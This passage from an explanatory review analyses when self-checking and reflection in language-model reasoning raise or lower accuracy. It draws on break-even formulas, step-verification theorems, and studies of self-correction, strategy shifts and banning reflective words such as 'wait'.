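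Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more losses on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, but in their tests with images the loss rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for open ones. This suggests that guessing is not the whole explanation, though open questions may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. Regardless, the model had not settled on a forced answer, so a check may not have caused its loss.

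*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports a much lower rate for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model produced eight traces for each of 367 problems, and 3.4% of the traces had a right answer at an early checkpoint and a wrong one at the end. According to the paper, this count depends on how often one asks the model for an answer, which may explain part of the difference from Caldarella and colleagues' result.

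The same study restarted traces from points where the model already had the right answer. New continuations kept that answer 47.9% of the time at the 12 points where the original trace had gone on to fail, and 98.0% of the time at all other points. For this model, further reasoning put few right answers at risk.

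## When can a check be worth making?

Whether checking raises accuracy depends on how often the first answers are right and how well the model checks them. Even if a model checks equally well on all questions, checking can raise its accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones, because on easy questions it has few wrong answers to fix and many right answers that it might change to wrong ones.

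### The break-even point

Five probabilities describe a single check:

- a: the first answer is right
- d: the model flags a wrong answer
- r: the model replaces a flagged wrong answer with the right one
- e: the model flags a right answer
- h: the model replaces a flagged right answer with a wrong one

The check repairs an answer only if the answer is wrong, the model flags it and the repair succeeds, which has probability (1 − a)dr. It spoils an answer with probability aeh. Therefore

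net gain = (1 − a)dr − aeh.

Take invented values of d = 0.5, r = 0.4, e = 0.1 and h = 0.3. The model then repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. If 60% of first answers are right, the net gain is 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.062, or 6.2 points. If 95% are right, it is 0.05 × 0.20 − 0.95 × 0.03 = −0.0185, so the same checker loses 1.85 points. The gain is zero at

a = dr / (dr + eh),

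which is about 0.87 here.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) uses two rates to judge a check: the share of wrong answers it corrects (dr) and the share of right answers it corrupts (eh). For the check to raise accuracy, dr must be more than a/(1 − a) times eh, where a is the accuracy before the check. That factor is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. In Kang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1-0528 gained accuracy even though 89.1% of its first candidates were right, so it must have corrected wrong answers at more than eight times the rate at which it corrupted right ones.

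The threshold for improvement was higher for GPT-4 in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where it began with 191 right answers out of 200 and ended with 183. To gain accuracy, it had to be more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to corrupt a right one. Reitich points out that the totals allow anywhere from zero to nine corrections, and so from eight to 17 corruptions. GPT-4 might therefore have corrected all nine of its initial errors and still lost accuracy by corrupting 17 right answers.

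Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates by asking 29 open-weight models to revise their answers. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it had started at 17.4%, far below its break-even point. The larger model spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell 1.1 points because it had started at 89.3%, slightly above its break-even point of about 87%.

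The two-rate formula is exact for any set of answers scored before and after a check. Splitting each rate into a flag and a change assumes that a model changes only the answers it flags, which may not hold. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, which would fit the split if r were about one third. But a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so it must have corrected many errors that it did not flag when asked to look for them.

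Repeated checks move accuracy towards the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit for a single question, assuming that each round starts from only the latest answer and that the rates stay fixed. With the invented values, accuracy would rise from 60% to 66.2%, then 71.0%, and eventually 87%, while a model that started at 95% would fall to 87%. A reasoning model has access to all its earlier checks, so its rates may change from round to round.

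### Why gains can peak at middle difficulty

If the rates are fixed, the gain given by the formula keeps growing as questions get harder. That is implausible, because a model that can't come close to solving a problem will often fail to recognise or repair a wrong answer to it. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate this, with d and r falling on the hardest questions while e and h stay at 0.1 and 0.3.

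| First answer right | d | r | Net gain, points | Net gain if d and r did not fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.2 | +3.3 | +13.1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.05 | +0.6 | +17.7 |

A peak can also arise when detection is equally good at every difficulty. Suppose the model responds to a flag by solving the problem afresh, with the same chance of success as before. Then r = a and h = 1 − a, and the formula becomes

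net gain = a(1 − a)(d − e).

This is largest when half of the first answers are right. It is positive whenever the model flags wrong answers more often than right ones, no matter how accurate the first answers are.

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and reviewing answers to these can improve accuracy substantially even when most first answers are wrong. In satisfiability problems, for example, the task is to find true/false values that make a logical formula true, and substituting the values shows whether a proposed solution works. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers to such problems. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. By contrast, on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning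 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

### The insurance argument

Most of the checks that Kang and colleagues counted were confirmatory, but a check that finds no error may still have been worth making if an error was likely enough beforehand.

A checker that confirms most answers can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. At 60% accuracy, the invented checker repairs 8.0% of answers and spoils 1.8%. If failed repairs leave the old answer in place, the other 90.2% of checks change nothing, and checking adds 6.2 points. A checker that repaired 1.8% and spoiled 8.0% would have the same confirmation rate but lower accuracy by 6.2 points. A model that wrote "Yes, that's correct" after every answer would confirm all of them and leave accuracy unchanged.

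For the argument to hold, the model must be able to find and repair the errors that are likely at that point, and it must not spoil too many right answers. The chance of an error also has to be high when the check begins, and each clean check lowers it. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the invented checker raises no flag, the chance rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 73%.

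A second check is then worth 3.2 points instead of 6.2. After another clean result, a third is worth 0.9, and a fourth would lose 0.6. Even these values for repeated checks are too high, because they are calculated as if each check had a fresh chance of catching the error. A model that redoes the same sum in the same way will probably miss the same mistake. Five reflective steps on the three easy sums of the duck problem are therefore hard to justify as a precaution.

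The gain also has to cover the price. Zhang proposes a rule that gives spoiled answers a weight λ relative to repairs and computing cost a price η. In the notation used here, a check is worth making if

(1 − a)dr − λaeh > η × cost.

If losing a right answer would badly hurt a user, that user would choose a high λ and so want fewer checks. The computation used for a check could also go to something else, such as a second independent attempt.

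Ideally, a model would check its answer only when it has reason to expect an error it can repair. Zhang trained classifiers to decide when to revise, using features of the first response such as confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model always revised, and 86.0% when a classifier chose. But on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that every classifier was evaluated on data independent of its training. The results suggest that selective checking can improve accuracy, but that features that predict a wrong answer do not always predict whether the model can repair it.

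### A theorem about checking every step

The formula above covers one check of a finished answer. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that checks each step as it goes. The model proposes a step and labels it right or wrong. If it labels the step wrong, it discards that step and draws another from the same point.

The theorem concerns a simplified task with these assumptions:

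- A solution takes n steps, and each accepted step brings the model one step closer to an answer.
- While the solution is on track, the model proposes a right step with probability μ.
- After it accepts a wrong step, it can no longer reach a right answer by going forward.
- It rejects right steps at a constant rate e₋ and accepts wrong steps at a constant rate e₊.
- It can make as many attempts as it needs.

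Under these assumptions, checking does not lower accuracy if and only if e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1. Since 1 − e₊ is the rate at which the model flags wrong steps, this is the condition d ≥ e, which requires only that the checker do no worse than random guessing.

The reason is visible in a single step. The chance that an accepted step is right is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊],

which exceeds μ whenever 1 − e₋ is greater than e₊. Suppose a ten-step problem has μ = 0.9. Without checks, the model succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If it catches half of wrong steps and rejects a tenth of right ones, 94.2% of accepted steps are right, and its success rate rises to about 55%. It needs only about 11.6 proposals on average to reach a right answer.

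The condition is easy to meet because a false alarm only wastes time. The model discards a right step and tries again with the same chance of success, as in the fresh-attempt case above. A language model that rejects a right answer may instead reason its way to a particular wrong one. Yu and colleagues also consider a case in which a rejected attempt suggests that the model handles the position poorly, so its next attempt is less likely to succeed. The limit on false alarms is then stricter.

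The experiments used transformers with about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, trained from scratch to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The models learned to check steps from correct labels supplied by a rule-based program. On the harder problems of the kind used in training, such as products of six- to eight-digit numbers, checking improved the results of the 4- and 16-million-parameter models. It did not reliably help the smallest models, and frequent false alarms badly hurt one of them. When attempts are limited, a model that keeps rejecting correct steps can run out before it finishes.

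Reinforcement learning on final answers then raised accuracy in multiplication, but it also made the models more lenient when checking. They rejected fewer right steps and accepted more wrong ones. This saves attempts, but it makes a model's approval of a step weaker evidence that the step is right. The study did not test whether the same happens in large reasoning models, which learn to check in ordinary language and rarely get a label for each step.

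### A theory of finding the first mistake

A model that knows an attempt has failed still has to decide what to change. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, study how much it helps to know where the attempt went wrong. In their theory, the model makes repeated attempts, keeping the failed ones in its context. After each failure, it identifies one step as invalid and becomes less likely to take that step again. Rejecting an early step rules out much more than rejecting the last one, because it excludes every solution that continues from that step.

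The main theorem rests on four assumptions. At every point on a correct solution, the model has at least a probability γ of taking a right next step. Once it has made the same first mistake in m failed attempts, it identifies that mistake with probability at least p after each further failure. Each identification divides the step's relative likelihood by a fixed factor, e^η (here e is the mathematical constant). And the model never resumes from a point it has already rejected. For solutions of up to n steps with up to W options at each, the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ then grows, apart from logarithmic factors, no faster than

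nWm + (nW / pη) log(1/γ) + (1/p²) log(1/δ).

Because n appears as a multiplier and not as an exponent, the theory allows a reflecting model to find a correct solution in a number of attempts that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By contrast, independent attempts at a 50-step solution, with an 80% chance of getting each step right, succeed only about once in 70,000 tries.

The advantage disappears if reflection finds mistakes too late. If the model can reject only steps in the second half of an n-step solution until it has exhausted them, and every wrong beginning can continue in at least two ways, its chance of choosing a right first step does not change during the first 2^(n/2) failures. For 50 steps, that is more than 33 million attempts. More generally, the work needed rises exponentially with the delay between the first mistake and the step the model rejects. False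 alarms do less damage because the work grows only in proportion to how often the model wrongly rejects each correct step. Wolf and colleagues also prove that making a step more likely because it seems right lowers the chance of success if the step is wrong.

The theory explains how reflection could make a search efficient, but not whether a model should recheck an answer that may already be right, which is the decision that matters most for confirmatory reflection. In the theory, the process stops as soon as it produces a right answer and reflects only on wrong ones. This amounts to perfect detection at the level of whole answers, with d = 1 and e = 0.

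Wolf and colleagues tested parts of this account. They inserted one error into artificial arithmetic and equation-solving traces and asked Qwen-3-4B-Instruct to identify the first wrong step. It often chose the right step but sometimes chose a later one. The model was prompted to check, and the errors were not its own. In a second test, they took a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME 2025 problems, cut them about every thousand tokens, and estimated how often new continuations from each cut would succeed. In successful traces, this estimated success rate mostly rose as the trace went on. Most changes between one self-correction and the next were small, some were negative, and a few were large gains. This is consistent with most reflections doing little and a few mattering greatly, but it does not test the predicted reduction in attempts. They also found that reasoning models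 often return to steps they have rejected, which violates the fourth assumption and accounts for many failed traces.

### Where models miss their own errors

All of these results depend on error detection. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* shows more directly than most studies how often it fails. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered multiple-choice questions and were then prompted to critically review their own reasoning. If the model accepted its answer, the process ended. Otherwise it wrote a new one, for up to ten rounds.

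| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o before and after | GPT-4o-mini before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exams | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA, Spanish specialist exams | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

The changes are small, and GPT-4o's loss on HeadQA was only two questions. GPT-4o accepted over 85% of its first answers on every benchmark. On PubMedQA, 29.2% of its first answers were wrong, so even if every answer it flagged had been wrong, it would have caught only about half of its errors. Both models were prompted to review their answers, and neither was a reasoning model.

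Models can fail to correct errors in their own output even when they can identify the same errors in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, 14 open models without reasoning training failed to correct an average of 64.5% of such errors. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. So a model that misses an error may still have the knowledge to spot it.

Detecting an error improves an answer only if the model can then fix it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer, and it could not copy a published item. Three of the eight models also judged the results. The tested model then had to explain each failure, write advice for itself and try again.

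The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, averaged over four ways of retrying. The judges flagged every failure and only failed questions were retried, so d = 1 and e = 0 by design, apart from the judges' mistakes. The models repaired only about 27% of the failures. When a retry failed, it broke the same kind of rule as before 85.4% of the time, compared with 74.7% if the kinds of failure had been shuffled at random. Retrying without any advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, so much of the improvement probably came from having another try. Here too the models reflected on request, so the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed the failures unaided.

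*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that take both images and text. The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained by reinforcement learning. They answered questions from GeoQA (geometry with diagrams) and MathVista (mixed visual mathematics), writing four or eight answers to each. The researchers then either took the most common answer or prompted the model to pick the best response. The majority vote was more accurate in 19 of 20 comparisons. For VLAA-Thinker-3B on GeoQA with four answers, the majority vote scored 46.4%, a single answer 44.2%, and the model's own choice 27.5%. One reason is that the model tended to solve the problem again when asked to judge. Hiding the image sometimes improved the choice (to 31.6% in this case), which suggests that the models made poor use of the image when checking. On MathVista, however, hiding the image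 made VLAA-Thinker-7B's choices worse.

Wu and colleagues also examined reflection that models produced without being prompted. GPT-4o labelled the responses that contained backtracking or verification. When the selected answer was wrong, the other sampled responses included a correct one with backtracking or verification in only 2.7% to 19.5% of cases, depending on the model. This is weak evidence about error detection, because a check in a correct response may not have found any error, and a wrong response may contain a check that missed the mistake.

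## Is reasoning that contains reflection more often right?

One way to judge spontaneous reflection is to compare traces that contain it with traces that don't. Researchers can compare very large numbers of traces because they don't have to intervene in the reasoning. But the results are hard to interpret, because models tend to reflect more on questions they are more likely to get wrong.

### The problem of difficulty

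Yan and colleagues sampled ten traces per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K and MATH-500. On both benchmarks, accuracy fell as the share of reflective steps rose. Hard questions usually trigger more reflection and also have lower accuracy, so they do not conclude that reflection does harm.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, and reflection makes no difference to its answers. It gets 95% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, and it reflects heavily on 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. Of the 1,000 heavily reflective traces, 590 are right (190 easy and 400 hard), or 59%. Of the other 1,000, 860 are right (760 easy and 100 hard), or 86%. The heavily reflective traces are 27 points less accurate overall, even though there is no gap within either group of questions.

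To remove this effect, researchers can compare different attempts at the same question.

### Changes of strategy in a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made a very large comparison of this kind. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They tested each copy at 20 points in its training, with eight attempts per problem at each of four temperatures (a setting for how random the choice of tokens is). This produced 723,200 traces. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B added 320,000 more on mathematics.

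The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.57% of traces with a reasoning shift and 16.44% of those without one. About four-fifths of this gap comes from combining the three tasks. The model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles, and about 83% of the shifts occurred on them. Even if traces with a shift had been as accurate as the others on each task, only 5.2% of them would have been right.

The results for mathematics alone are more informative. The last column of the table comes from a regression with problem fixed effects, which compares attempts at the same problem.

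| Model | Traces with a shift | Right with a shift | Right without | Raw gap, points | Same-problem gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −37.9 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −17.6 | −5.3 |

More than half of the raw gap disappears for every model, but a penalty of 5 to 8 points remains. At the highest temperature alone, the penalty is 6 to 8 points. The shifts also did not become more helpful during training. An appendix lists smaller penalties of 0.3 to 1.1 points for the smallest model at lower temperatures, but these equal the raw gap multiplied by the share of traces with a shift, so they do not appear to be same-problem estimates.

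The length limit may explain part of the remaining penalty. The mathematics prompt allows only 750 tokens, so a model that abandons its strategy halfway has few tokens left to complete another. The same prompting may also have lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested. On MATH-500, R1 was right in 54.3% of traces without a shift and 20.4% of traces with one. Both figures are far below the 90.6% that Kang and colleagues measured for an updated R1 on a set of benchmarks that included much harder problems, so these results provide little evidence about shifts in R1's reasoning at its usual length.

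The paper also gives two different ranges for R1's shift rate on MATH-500, 0.00 to 0.25% in the main text and 4.70 to 5.17% in the table the text cites. The higher range matches the paper's other table and its appendix text, so the lower one is probably left over from an earlier analysis.

### The crossword results

On crosswords, 20.1% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 9.6% of the others. Shifted traces were ahead by 28, 25 and 16 percentage points at the three lower temperatures, but behind by 4.5 points at the highest. In the same-problem comparison, their advantage was 3.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

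The large advantage at temperature zero rests on less evidence than it seems. At that setting the software always picks the most probable token, so the eight attempts at each clue should be nearly identical, and the 197 traces with a shift probably amount to about 25 distinct ones.

Another table in the paper reports a disadvantage of 6.2 points for the same number of crossword traces. The paper doesn't explain the conflict, but it may have used two sets of labels. At the highest temperature, shifts appear in 2.4% of crossword traces in the main analysis but only 0.1% in a later check, although the paper describes the same GPT-4o method for both. The crossword results therefore don't establish whether shifts are associated with right or wrong answers.

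### How a helpful shift can look harmful

Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but some attempts still go worse than others. If a model changes strategy mainly when its reasoning has gone wrong, the attempts with a shift were already more likely to fail before the shift.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one question. In 80 of them the first strategy works well, the model never changes it, and 72 answers are right. In the other 20 the first strategy works badly. The model changes strategy in ten of these and gets three right, and it keeps the same strategy in the other ten and gets one right. Changing strategy has tripled the chance of a right answer in these 20 attempts, from 10% to 30%. Yet across all 100 attempts, only 30% of those with a change of strategy are right, compared with 81% (73 of 90) of those without one.

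Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare patients who received a drug with those who didn't, because doctors give drugs to people who are ill. The penalty of 5 to 8 points shows that a shift is a sign of trouble in these models, but not that they would have done better without it.

### How rare is a strict "aha moment"?

The strict test for an "aha moment" has three conditions: the model failed on the problem earlier in training, it rarely shifted strategy on the problem then, and its traces with a shift are more accurate than all its traces together. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro applied the test to each pair of problem and training checkpoint (a saved version of the model), requiring earlier accuracy and shift rates to stay below set limits. With eight attempts per problem and limits of 1/8, the model must never have solved the problem or shifted strategy on it at any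 earlier checkpoint. In a search over several limits, the settings chosen for mathematics flagged between 0.05% and 0.57% of the pairs, depending on the temperature. Even these counts are probably too high, because at two temperatures the flagged pairs had a negative average gain in accuracy, which would be impossible if every pair met the third condition.

In one flagged example, the model had to find the smallest value of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for four positive numbers that add up to 1. In one attempt, it found that its approach gave no finite minimum, switched to an inequality between two kinds of average, and reached the right answer, 64. This was the only one of the eight attempts that contained a shift, and the only one that was right. The calculated gain is 87.5 points (100% accuracy with a shift minus 12.5% across all eight attempts), but it depends on a single trace that might have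 succeeded by luck.

The definition also excludes many shifts in strategy that could be useful. A shift doesn't count as an "aha moment" if the model often changes strategy on that problem or has solved it before. The rarity of "aha moments" is good evidence against sudden insight during this training, but weak evidence about whether ordinary reflection helps.

### Self-correction and Behavioral Lift

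Nyandwi and colleagues reached a more favourable result for self-correction. They had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 responses from 15 models and calculated each behaviour's Behavioral Lift:

Lift = P(right, given the behaviour) − P(right, given no such behaviour).

The table below shows four of the behaviours. In hypothesis testing, the model considers alternatives. In uncertainty acknowledgment, it expresses doubt, and in confidence calibration, its expressed certainty matches the strength of its reasoning. The first three columns of figures cover 8,282 responses from eight text-only models. The last two come from a separate test of a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Each version generated eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 questions, and the researchers compared traces with and without each behaviour on the same question.

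| Behaviour | Right when present | Right when absent | Lift, points | Same question, reasoning model | Same question, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Confidence calibration | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

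When traces for the same question are compared, the reasoning model's expressed doubt has almost no association with accuracy. This suggests that much of doubt's negative lift comes from hard questions. Self-correction has a larger advantage in the same-question test, which would be expected if question difficulty had hidden part of it. But the two figures cover different models and benchmarks, so difficulty may not explain the whole change. The +26.7 points is an average over 132 questions that had traces of both kinds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 33 points.

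Combining models can distort the lift, just as combining questions can. The lift of uncertainty acknowledgment is −14.5 points among the text-only reasoning models and −24.4 among the other models, but −13.9 when all are combined. The combined figure is closer to zero than either because the reasoning models express doubt far more often and are somewhat more accurate.

Self-correction is also positively associated with correct answers in models other than small text-only ones. The lift was +20.1 points in models that also take images. Nyandwi and colleagues also found a lift of +14.1 points in seven frontier models from five providers on GPQA-Diamond, although they labelled only the visible responses, not any hidden reasoning.

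Lift is still only an association. A trace already on a promising path may be more likely both to contain a successful correction and to end with the right answer. This bias would make reflection look more helpful than it is, whereas the bias in the example of the 100 attempts made it look less helpful.

### Recovery after a failure

Nyandwi and colleagues calculated a Recovery Rate, which is the share of responses that reach the right answer among those in which the judge found at least one failure, such as an invalid inference or a misread question. On MATH-500, the rate was 40.8% for reasoning models and 17.8% for the others. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, reasoning models had the lower rate, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. They were also less accurate overall on this test (54.1% compared with 58.4%), perhaps because quickly recognizing the form of an argument helps on it.

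Among traces with a failure, those that contained a self-correction were right 39 points more often than those that did not. This is the study's strongest result in favour of reflection, but it follows partly from how the judge labels traces. When a model fixes an error, the judge can record both a failure and a self-correction, and the answer will probably be right, whereas an error left alone will probably make the answer wrong. The 39-point gap therefore reflects the value of repairing an error and does not measure how often a model that starts to check will find one. The comparison also covers only 4,778 traces, although the judge found logical failures in more than 7,000.

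The recovery rates are also too high, because the list of failures includes the "lucky guess", a right answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning, which by definition counts as a recovery. On MATH-500, the judge found lucky guesses in 7.9% of the reasoning models' responses.

The effect of lucky guesses can be estimated from the published accuracies. Responses without a failure were right 96 to 99% of the time, which implies that about 12% of the reasoning models' responses on MATH-500 had a failure and still ended right. Lucky guesses would then make up about two-thirds of these recoveries, and a similar share for the other models. Excluding them would lower the recovery rate from 40.8% to roughly 19% for the reasoning models and from 17.8% to roughly 7% for the others. The reasoning models would still recover more often, but most of their detected failures lead to wrong answers.

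### Expressed doubt and calibrated confidence

Reasoning models acknowledge uncertainty in 25 to 85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4 to 28% for non-reasoning models. An example from Qwen3-4B shows that a model can express justified doubt and still fail to correct itself. Asked about a figure skater who faces north and turns 2,250 degrees to the right, the model correctly reduces this to a quarter turn, but then goes back and forth between east and west, writes that it is confused and gives a wrong answer.

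In a response that the judge labelled as calibrated, by contrast, the model solves 2⁸ = 4ˣ, gets x = 4, confirms it by substitution and again with logarithms, and becomes more confident as the results agree. All of these checks confirm the original answer, so a response can receive the label most strongly linked to accuracy for reflection that did not change its answer.

The size of that link is uncertain because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labeled the responses. A well-calibrated model will sometimes be wrong when it says it is unsure. But GPT-4o rated only 0.6% of the text-only models' wrong responses as well calibrated, which suggests that it rarely gave credit for appropriate doubt. Nyandwi and colleagues argue that the label must capture more than a right answer, because GPT-4o also rated only 3.4% of lucky guesses as well calibrated. This is a fair point, but GPT-4o assigned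 the lucky-guess and calibration labels in the same reading.

In a test of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a prompt that asked for doubt at every step lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Another prompt, which asked the model to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant knowledge and notice missing information, raised accuracy to 90.6% and 62.0%. Neither prompt made a statistically significant difference on GPQA. The prompts changed several behaviours at once, so the gains can't be credited to calibration alone, but the losses suggest that routine expressions of doubt can lower accuracy.

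### Why the two studies seem to disagree

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that traces with a shift are less accurate, and Nyandwi and colleagues found that traces with a self-correction are more accurate. These results can both be true, because the two studies count different events. A change of strategy counts as a shift even if the new strategy fails. Self-correction includes small repairs within a strategy that works.

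For example, one model in the Behavioral Lift study calculates 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. It gets −50 with one grouping of the terms and −51 with another, then recounts the terms and correctly settles on −50. This is a self-correction, but human annotators following the instructions in the study of shifts would exclude it as a minor arithmetic fix.

The models also differ. The three that produced the million traces had only brief reinforcement learning and a limit of 750 tokens for mathematics. The reasoning models in the Behavioral Lift study had much more training in long reasoning, and the text-only ones could write at least 8,192 tokens. Within that study, self-correction had a much smaller advantage in the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Corrections may be more reliable in models trained to reason at length, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of training.

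The two studies also gave their judges different information. In the study of shifts, the prompt gave GPT-4o the problem and the trace but not the correct answer. In the other study, GPT-4o had the correct answer and may have been more likely to label a revision a correction when it led to that answer. This would increase the lift of self-correction even in same-question comparisons. Other judge models and a manual check mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but they could share its bias if they also had the answer. Labeling the same traces again without the answer would test for this bias.

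### Comparing a trace with itself

Comparing the first and last answers within a trace keeps the question and the attempt the same. Kang and colleagues did this for mathematics. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did it for 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures or arrangements of characters stand for a word or phrase. *AhaPro* tested 11 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

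Every model was more accurate at the end of its traces than at the start, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and replaced 5.9% of its right ones with wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%. MiniMax M3 corrected only 3.9% of its wrong first answers and replaced 11.1% of its right ones with wrong ones, but it still gained 2.3 points because only 10.5% of its first answers were right.

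For the benchmark, Guo and colleagues also scored each stage of a trace, from the first answer to the last, on its answer, the evidence it used and whether the two fitted together. Depending on the model, 7.7 to 60.2% of the improvements found through reflection were lost later in the reasoning. Doubao 2.1 Pro, for instance, lost 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found. In 32.7 to 66.9% of the traces where a model explicitly noticed a conflict, it made no effective revision afterward. Comparing traces only by whether they contain reflection groups these failures with the successes.

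The accuracy gains were measured only on traces in which the researchers could compare a first and a final answer, so they may not apply to all traces. Doubao 2.1 Pro's final accuracy was 86.4% in this subset but 41.2% on the full set of puzzles. The recorded reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 105 characters per puzzle, so it probably omits much of what the model wrote.

How often such events appear depends on the task. Guo and colleagues counted 0.53 "aha moments" per problem on rebus puzzles and 0.32 on AIME 2024, but only 0.03 on MATH-500. Their definition is looser than the three-part one, since it requires a substantial revision supported by evidence but no history of earlier failure. Even so, the low count on MATH-500 suggests that shifts were rare in the million traces partly because models seldom need to change strategy on its problems.

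## What happens when reflection is suppressed or forced?

Researchers can test how reflection affects accuracy by changing how much a model reflects and comparing its accuracy on the same questions with and without the change. Traces that the model writes freely cannot show this effect, because whatever made the model reflect, such as a hard question or a bad start, may also have affected its answer. With this method, hard questions and bad starts occur in both conditions, so they cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

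The comparison can mislead, however, because the intervention may change more than reflection. A method meant to remove reflection may also shorten ordinary reasoning, and one meant to add it may help simply because the model gets more tokens to work with.

### Banning reflective words

The bluntest way to suppress reflection is to stop a model from writing the words that introduce it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) call their version NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 a total of 32 times and picked out frequent words. The published list has 17 entries, ranging from "wait", "hmm" and "double-check" to "but", "now" and "any". A program then finds every token in the model's vocabulary that contains one of these words, and the researchers remove accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

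A model gives each possible next token v a score z(v) and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = e^z(v) / Σ e^z(u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. NoWait replaces the score of every banned token with a large negative number. The probability of that token drops to almost zero, and the remaining tokens take over its share. Suppose "Wait", "So", "Now" and "Then" each have a probability of 0.25 at the start of a step. NoWait bans "Wait" and "Now", so "So" and "Then" rise to 0.5 each.

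The table shows the effect on accuracy and length for three reasoning models.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +4.3 points, 30% fewer tokens | −2.0 points, 16% fewer | +1.3 points, 31% fewer |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | +6.0 points, 28% fewer | −0.7 points, 26% fewer | +3.3 points, 23% fewer |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 points, 13% fewer | +2.0 points, 16% fewer | −2.2 points, 14% fewer |

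The AIME score changes come from only a few answers. Each year's AIME has 30 questions and the researchers ran it five times, so QwQ-32B's gain of 1.3 points is two answers out of 150. Some gains may also come from the length limit, because a trace that reached 32,768 tokens before finishing counted as wrong. Shortening traces can therefore raise the score even if the reflection removed did no harm.

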